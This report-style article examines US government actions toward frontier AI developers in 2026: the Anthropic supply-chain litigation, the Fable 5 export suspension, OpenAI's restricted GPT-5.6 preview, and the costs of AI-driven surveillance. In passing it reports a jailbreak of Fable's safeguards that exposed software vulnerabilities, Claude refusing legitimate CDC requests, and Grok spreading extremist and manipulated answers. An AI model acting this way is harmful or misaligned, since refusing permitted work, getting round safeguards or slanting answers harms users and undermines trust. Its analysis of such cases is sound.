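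Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even if they were lawful, while OpenAI mostly left the limits to the law and added its own ways to monitor for breaches. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some written limits. It's hard to tell from outside how much the final draft of Anthropic's contract differed from the one OpenAI signed.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had based one designation on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence purchasing law, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Congress allowed challenges under § 4713 only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco and a Biden appointee, heard the case about § 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

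Lin temporarily blocked all of these measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed.

Lin found first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Amodei's public statements about AI in war and surveillance were protected, and the government didn't dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. As evidence of motive, Lin cited Hegseth's accusations of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's written statement that the risk grew as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

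The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin thought this unproven, partly because government lawyers had argued that Anthropic could sabotage a model whatever its contract allowed. She inferred that accepting the terms wouldn't have saved the company, which seems strained, since Hegseth's ultimatum offered Anthropic that way out. But the ultimatum also raises a problem for the government, because a signed contract shouldn't have reassured officials who really feared secret sabotage.

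Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. It had labeled the company a security threat and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first showing it the evidence or letting it respond. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". An urgent threat can justify acting first and hearing the company later, but Lin saw no sign of urgency.

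Advance notice could have made a difference, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

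Finally, Lin found that the designation violated § 3252. That statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which she read as meaning hidden, hostile acts, not open insistence on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped legally required steps. Hegseth never explained to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

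But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also stressed that the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail.

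The majority started with the definition in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and held that this requires no bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions", but thought the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

They also took a different view of the technology. Anthropic may have no switch to turn Claude off, they argued, but it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". An army will fall behind if it keeps using the version it tested in 2026, so it depends on what the supplier decides to train next.

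The majority also gave weight to an incident that Lin had thought minor. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Lin recorded that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

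The majority held that any mistake in giving Anthropic notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent the company its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind. The judges also held that the need to act quickly allowed him to exclude the company before hearing from it.

On free speech, they agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. In their view, Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a contract term he thought essential.

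Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, Congress hadn't meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that officials dislike. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

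### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The § 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The § 4713 designation |
| Whose acts the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile purpose? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |
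| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, because nothing was urgent | Lawful because of urgency, and harmless anyway |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252, which it considered narrower. Congress did choose broader words in 2018, replacing "adversary" with "any person". But the majority's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad, because every software company changes its product between versions, and many limit what customers may do with it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C.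 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed a ban covering every agency and a boycott reaching private business, and a disagreement about military contract terms can't easily explain either. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own supply chain, which Anthropic's refusal more plausibly explains. But the majority drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from a memo by Michael, and Lin treated his complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press as direct evidence of retaliation. Those complaints seem very likely to have played some part in the removal.

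Timing affected the question of notice. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a decision that Hegseth had reconsidered and confirmed after hearing from Anthropic, while Lin reviewed the government's actions in February and March, before it had given the company any chance to respond.

The judges also deferred to the military to different degrees. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin agreed that judges owe the government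 deference on national security, but she compared its claims with its behaviour. In April, for example, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Government lawyers conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful military operations?

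The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Officers answer to the president and Congress, whom voters choose, and nobody elected Amodei. A missile manufacturer doesn't get to approve targets, and a commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

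Two incidents support this argument. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would work badly during a missile attack. Also in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but the case shows that restrictions trained into a model can interrupt legitimate government work. Even an early critic of the designation, writing for the legal website Lawfare, accepted that Claude raised real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier.

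Still, Anthropic had less control than the word "veto" implies. It couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic could have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

The best reply to the government is that it could have stopped buying Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Ending the contract would have given the military full control of its operations without affecting Anthropic's other customers. The government raised a fair concern that Claude might still reach military systems through subcontractors, but Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The Pentagon could also have banned Claude from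 particular military systems. The D.C. Circuit answered that Hegseth was entitled to a "clean break" rather than a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

A clean break might justify removing Claude from everything the Pentagon uses, but it doesn't justify telling its boot manufacturer to drop Claude or ordering the Treasury to stop using it. Those measures gave the military no extra control over its operations, but they showed other AI companies what might happen if they refused. An article in Just Security similarly argues that Congress created the designation process to protect a small set of highly sensitive systems, not to sanction companies.

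The reply is weaker if the government can't find another supplier. Only a few companies make frontier models, and if all of them refused to allow a lawful use, their executives really would be setting military policy. Congress could then pass a law, or the government could try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Either step would at least make the government defend its need in public. This problem did not arise in February 2026, because OpenAI signed an agreement within hours.

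### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those nobody suspects of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample.

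In California, the government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Further appeals in the two cases could take years, according to a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny cites.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removes the legal basis for the wider ban, so civilian agencies can buy Claude and military contractors can use it in their other business. Both may still hesitate. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon has little to gain from risking Hegseth's disapproval, since he can decline to renew its contract without giving a reason.

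## Who decides when a frontier model is released in the United States?

American developers formally decide when to release a model, because no federal law requires them to ask permission and the review set up by President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary. But within four weeks of that order, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide and had got OpenAI to hold back a third.

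### The review Trump ordered

The administration was worried about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, to selected partners instead of the public, according to The Information. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic says a later version, Mythos 5, finds and exploits such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

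Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft order, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Fortune (2026) reports that he later signed the order without a ceremony.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a five-stage review.

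1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is over the threshold.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
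5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, not before release to the public. The order sets no time limit on the fourth stage, so it would allow a model to stay with a few approved companies for months.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would give an official no basis for using this process to complain about a chatbot's political answers.

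The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't rely on that section to impose such a requirement, but a later clause expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Developers can't enforce this limit in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

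The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". It also noted that putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI was unusual. The alternative was CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had published some of its results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them days after Trump signed the order. Any such ban was incomplete, since CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that summer.

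### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*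 (2026).

The two sides roughly agree on what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

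Anthropic's later tests support its side. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but its claim is specific enough for other companies to check. The public heard the government's case mainly from Sacks, who gave no comparable detail.

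Even so, Sacks's account would justify some response. A company that discovers a hole in its safeguards should close it, and Anthropic did so only after the letter. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

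Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, and Fable was back online the next day.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also announced that it would give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, advance copies of its reports on cyber threats, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and some of them clearly were. No public evidence shows that officials demanded any of them in exchange for lifting the controls. But the government had just switched off Anthropic's best product, which left the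 company in a poor position to refuse help, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of this was voluntary.

### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), supports this reading because it uses "deemed export", a term from those regulations.

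The regulations cover technical information as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, this legally counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

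Whether the law stretches that far depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers it might need to fix the jailbreak.
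- **Particular answers.** The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which can be software for cyberattacks. Sending a foreign user working attack code might therefore be an export. Helping the same user with a cover letter would not be.
- **Use of the model.** A foreign customer who uses American software over the internet gets the results but not the software, and export law has traditionally not covered this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

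Anthropic's description of the letter fits the third possibility, where the government's legal position is weakest. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to stop the dangerous answers, so the ban had to cover harmless ones too. The legal question would then depend on the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, and stronger than the one for the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. That assessment seems fair for controls on dangerous answers, but much less so for a ban covering every question a foreigner might ask. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days and left the legal question open, so another developer could receive the same kind of letter.

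### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

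OpenAI agreed, and opened the preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reports. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) likewise describes around 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that the company just passed on a list. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with his own employees.

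CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

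The official was right about the law. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, and no public evidence shows that anyone threatened it. But the request became public less than two weeks after Commerce had taken a rival's best models off the market in a single evening. A sensible executive would have wondered whether GPT-5.6 would be next, which gave OpenAI a very good reason to comply. The reasonable-listener test from *NRA v. Vullo* concerns the punishment of speech, so it doesn't apply directly to a request about hacking risks, but it is a useful guide here.

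The delay was short. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before the preview, and the public waited another 13 days after it. The delay was a small burden for OpenAI, which could afford to keep engineers in Washington. It might have been much harder on a smaller developer that needed the revenue from a launch.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the review. They finished by 3 August, and on 4 August the White House went through the framework with staff from the large technology companies. It does not plan to publish the framework, so only companies that may take part can see it, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

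Some of this secrecy comes from the order, which classifies the benchmark. There is good reason for that, since a developer could train a model to score just under a known threshold, and a foreign government could learn what American agencies worry about most. But the order didn't classify the framework itself. Asked about this, a White House official gave no security reason for withholding it and said only that the administration wouldn't necessarily share unclassified material with everybody, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

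The public knows about the framework through leaks. People who had heard about the meetings said that a covered model must be closed, highly capable and a risk to national security. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities, so officials would have a lot of room to decide which models qualify.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that models with open weights are exempt, according to three people who spoke to POLITICO. This is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release matters more for weights that nobody can recall once they are published. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable. The exemption makes more sense as a bet that open models will stay behind the best closed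 ones. It also spares American developers of open models a burden that their Chinese competitors would never accept. If open models catch up in hacking ability, the exemption will cover the models that are hardest to control.

Smaller companies complain that they lack information about the review. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the White House to publish the framework. Stan observes that the companies that have read it are the big ones. Few small developers are likely to build a state-of-the-art closed model, so the review will rarely burden them. Small companies' bigger problem is access, because a security start-up that isn't a trusted partner may have to wait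 for a model that its larger rivals already have.

The White House had still not released the framework on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), and there has been no sign of publication since. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments.

### The accord and its deadlines

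On 29 September Trump also reached a public agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI). A hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had increased pressure for safety rules. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on internal controls, outside audits and an independent committee of each company's board. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from breaking into other systems.

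Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced any means of enforcing it. As reported, none of its four points gives the government a say in release dates.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. They agreed on five deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

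| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping its promises |

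These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies face no penalty for missing them. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. No one has fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor.

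The choice of officials matters more when the rules are this loose. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a security risk and now helps oversee a voluntary agreement with the company.

### Licensing without a law

The officials' strongest argument is that they can act faster than Congress. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do a lot of damage in the months Congress would need to pass a law, and early access gives banks and utilities time to repair their systems before release. On this view, a short delay for a few powerful models is a minor drawback, and companies that cooperate still get their products to market.

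Altman accepted that bargain for GPT-5.6. He told staff that the limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly. But OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a stronger government role than OpenAI does. Two days before the Commerce letter, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

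Critics from different political camps object that the government now has something like a licensing power, without the standard, deadline and route of appeal that a licensing law would set. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Anthropic of inviting government controls but still called the Fable order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, by contrast, criticised the June order for not making the review binding. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes both.

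Foreign governments have a related complaint, because some were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "baffling" coming from an administration that had loosened controls on chip exports to China. The order cut US allies off from an AI system they depended on, a week after Trump had issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure that no company could do this to them.

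The critics are right that officials have broad discretion and use much of it in secret. They shut down a commercial model with a letter that didn't explain the danger, they approved OpenAI's first customers individually, and they have kept the review rules private. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

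The more serious fear is that officials will make release depend on politics, for example by holding back a model until its developer changes the model's answer about an election or drops a public criticism. The Fable case gives some grounds for suspicion. Pete Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the Commerce order. He wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move," referring to throwing the company out of the Pentagon. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which could mean almost anything.

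The rest of the evidence suggests that the government acted for security reasons. Anthropic described only one change to Fable, the classifier against hacking, and the government restored access in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. No report has shown that officials asked either company to change a model's political answers. A desire to punish Anthropic may have made Commerce act faster, but it can't explain the treatment of GPT-5.6.

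This evidence is reassuring about June and July 2026, but it is a weak guide to later releases. Officials and developers negotiate in private, and a developer that wants its next model approved quickly has a reason not to reveal an improper demand. If an official did ask for a model to give friendlier answers about the president, outsiders might see only a short delay and some extra testing, as they did with GPT-5.6.

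## How could frontier AI deepen coordination between states and platforms?

US officials have pressed AI companies with letters, contracts and export rules, tools that long predate chatbots. Frontier AI could expand what officials and platforms can do together. Models can read messages at very little cost, and a single company can change the answers its model gives millions of people. Models can also produce persuasive arguments, and in time they might do the jobs of people who would refuse an order. There is good evidence that models can read messages cheaply, but the fear that they will replace people who would refuse orders is still mostly a forecast.

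### Reading a billion messages a day

Computers have collected data in bulk for decades, but people still had to interpret it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) that "spying is limited by the need for human labor." According to Just Security, the US National Security Agency once recorded nearly every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Storing a country's calls is much easier than listening to them. Keyword filters help, but Schneier notes that they are crude and easy to evade.

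A language model removes most of the labour of reading messages. Suppose a messaging service carries a billion messages a day, each 50 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process and companies charge for). OpenAI charges business customers $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest text model, so processing all 50 billion tokens would cost $5,000 a day.

At ten seconds each, people would need about 2.8 million hours to read a billion messages. That is an eight-hour day's work for roughly 347,000 people, at least four times as many censors as King, Pan and Roberts estimated for all of China's internet companies in 2014. The table compares Luna with a mid-priced model from Google Cloud, the strongest model on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, and human readers paid an assumed $5 an hour.

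| Reader | Price | Cost of a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens | $5,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 per million tokens | $37,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 per million tokens | $400,000 |
| People | $5 an hour | $13.9 million |

The model prices cover only reading the messages. Adding 1,000 tokens of instructions to each message, at OpenAI's discount for repeated text, and having Luna answer with a one-token label would raise the bill to about $15,500. That is still about a thousandth of the human cost. Prices are also falling fast. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens, according to Willison's weblog, so reading the messages alone would then have cost $50,000. A month later the company cut that price by about 80 per cent, partly under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6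 prices* (2026). A government that didn't want OpenAI to see the messages could run one of those open models on its own computers.

Errors are a bigger obstacle than price. Suppose the model catches 99 per cent of the messages officials want and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The share of its flags that are right then depends on how common the wanted messages are. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) classed 2.7 per cent of a random sample of Bluesky posts as unsafe. At that rate, about 73 per cent of the model's flags would be right. But if officials are looking for people planning a protest, perhaps one message in 100,000 qualifies. In a billion messages, the model would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 real ones and wrongly flag about 10 million others, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

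Real error rates may well exceed 1 per cent. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and older classifiers on tweets. In every language, automatic moderation would have either removed a lot of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. However, hate speech is unusually hard to define, and models have improved since GPT-5.1.

A government can also check the flags. At ten seconds each, about 3,500 people could review 10 million flags in a day. GPT-6.2 Astra could reread them for $4,000, although it would probably repeat some of Luna's mistakes. The hate speech researchers simulated a similar arrangement, in which software ranks tweets and people review the worst. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, but at least ten times as many were needed for Arabic.

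How much the remaining errors matter depends on what officials do with the results. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of AI moderators, scores each model by the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of messages that are harmful and λ is how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The best model changes as π and λ change. A prosecutor who has to prove each case in court should choose a low λ, because false alarms waste her time and could put innocent people on trial. A ministry that wants to stop a protest this weekend would choose a high one and accept that it will delete millions of harmless messages. False alarms might even help the ministry by making people more cautious, as China's vague rules do. So errors protect people mainly in countries where officials have to justify what they do to individuals.

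AI makes messages inexpensive to read, but a government still has to buy them, demand them or persuade a platform to scan them, and it can't easily read encrypted ones. A platform's cooperation therefore becomes more valuable to the government, because the government can now use everything the platform holds.

### One change, millions of answers

A developer can change what its chatbot tells every user by editing a few lines of text. The best-documented examples come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

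In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. It included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the line.

On 14 May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and monitor its answers around the clock.

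The worst incident came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and said that a faulty update had been live for 16 hours and that the underlying model hadn't changed. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as its agreement with Anthropic.

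No government is known to have asked for any of these changes, so they are evidence of what a developer can do rather than of coordination. But they show how few people are needed to make such a change. By xAI's account, one employee changed Grok's instructions in February without anyone's approval. A newspaper owner who wanted every article to raise the same claim would need the help of editors and reporters, some of whom would object or resign.

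People noticed these changes because they were clumsy. Users found the February instruction by asking for it, and the later answers were so strange that they made headlines within hours. It would be harder to notice if a developer trained a model to slightly favor one party, because there would be no instruction to find and each answer would look reasonable by itself. Outsiders could detect such a slant by asking the same questions before and after each update, but they would still struggle to tell an official's influence from an honest attempt to correct a bias, as with the US government's own chatbot and the 2020 election.

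Competition offers some protection, since a user who distrusts Grok can ask Claude or Gemini. That protection would fail if officials pressed every major developer for the same change, as Missouri's attorney general did when he wrote to four companies about their chatbots' rankings of presidents.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Controlling a chatbot's answers matters more if those answers change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

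In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The best human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

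| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

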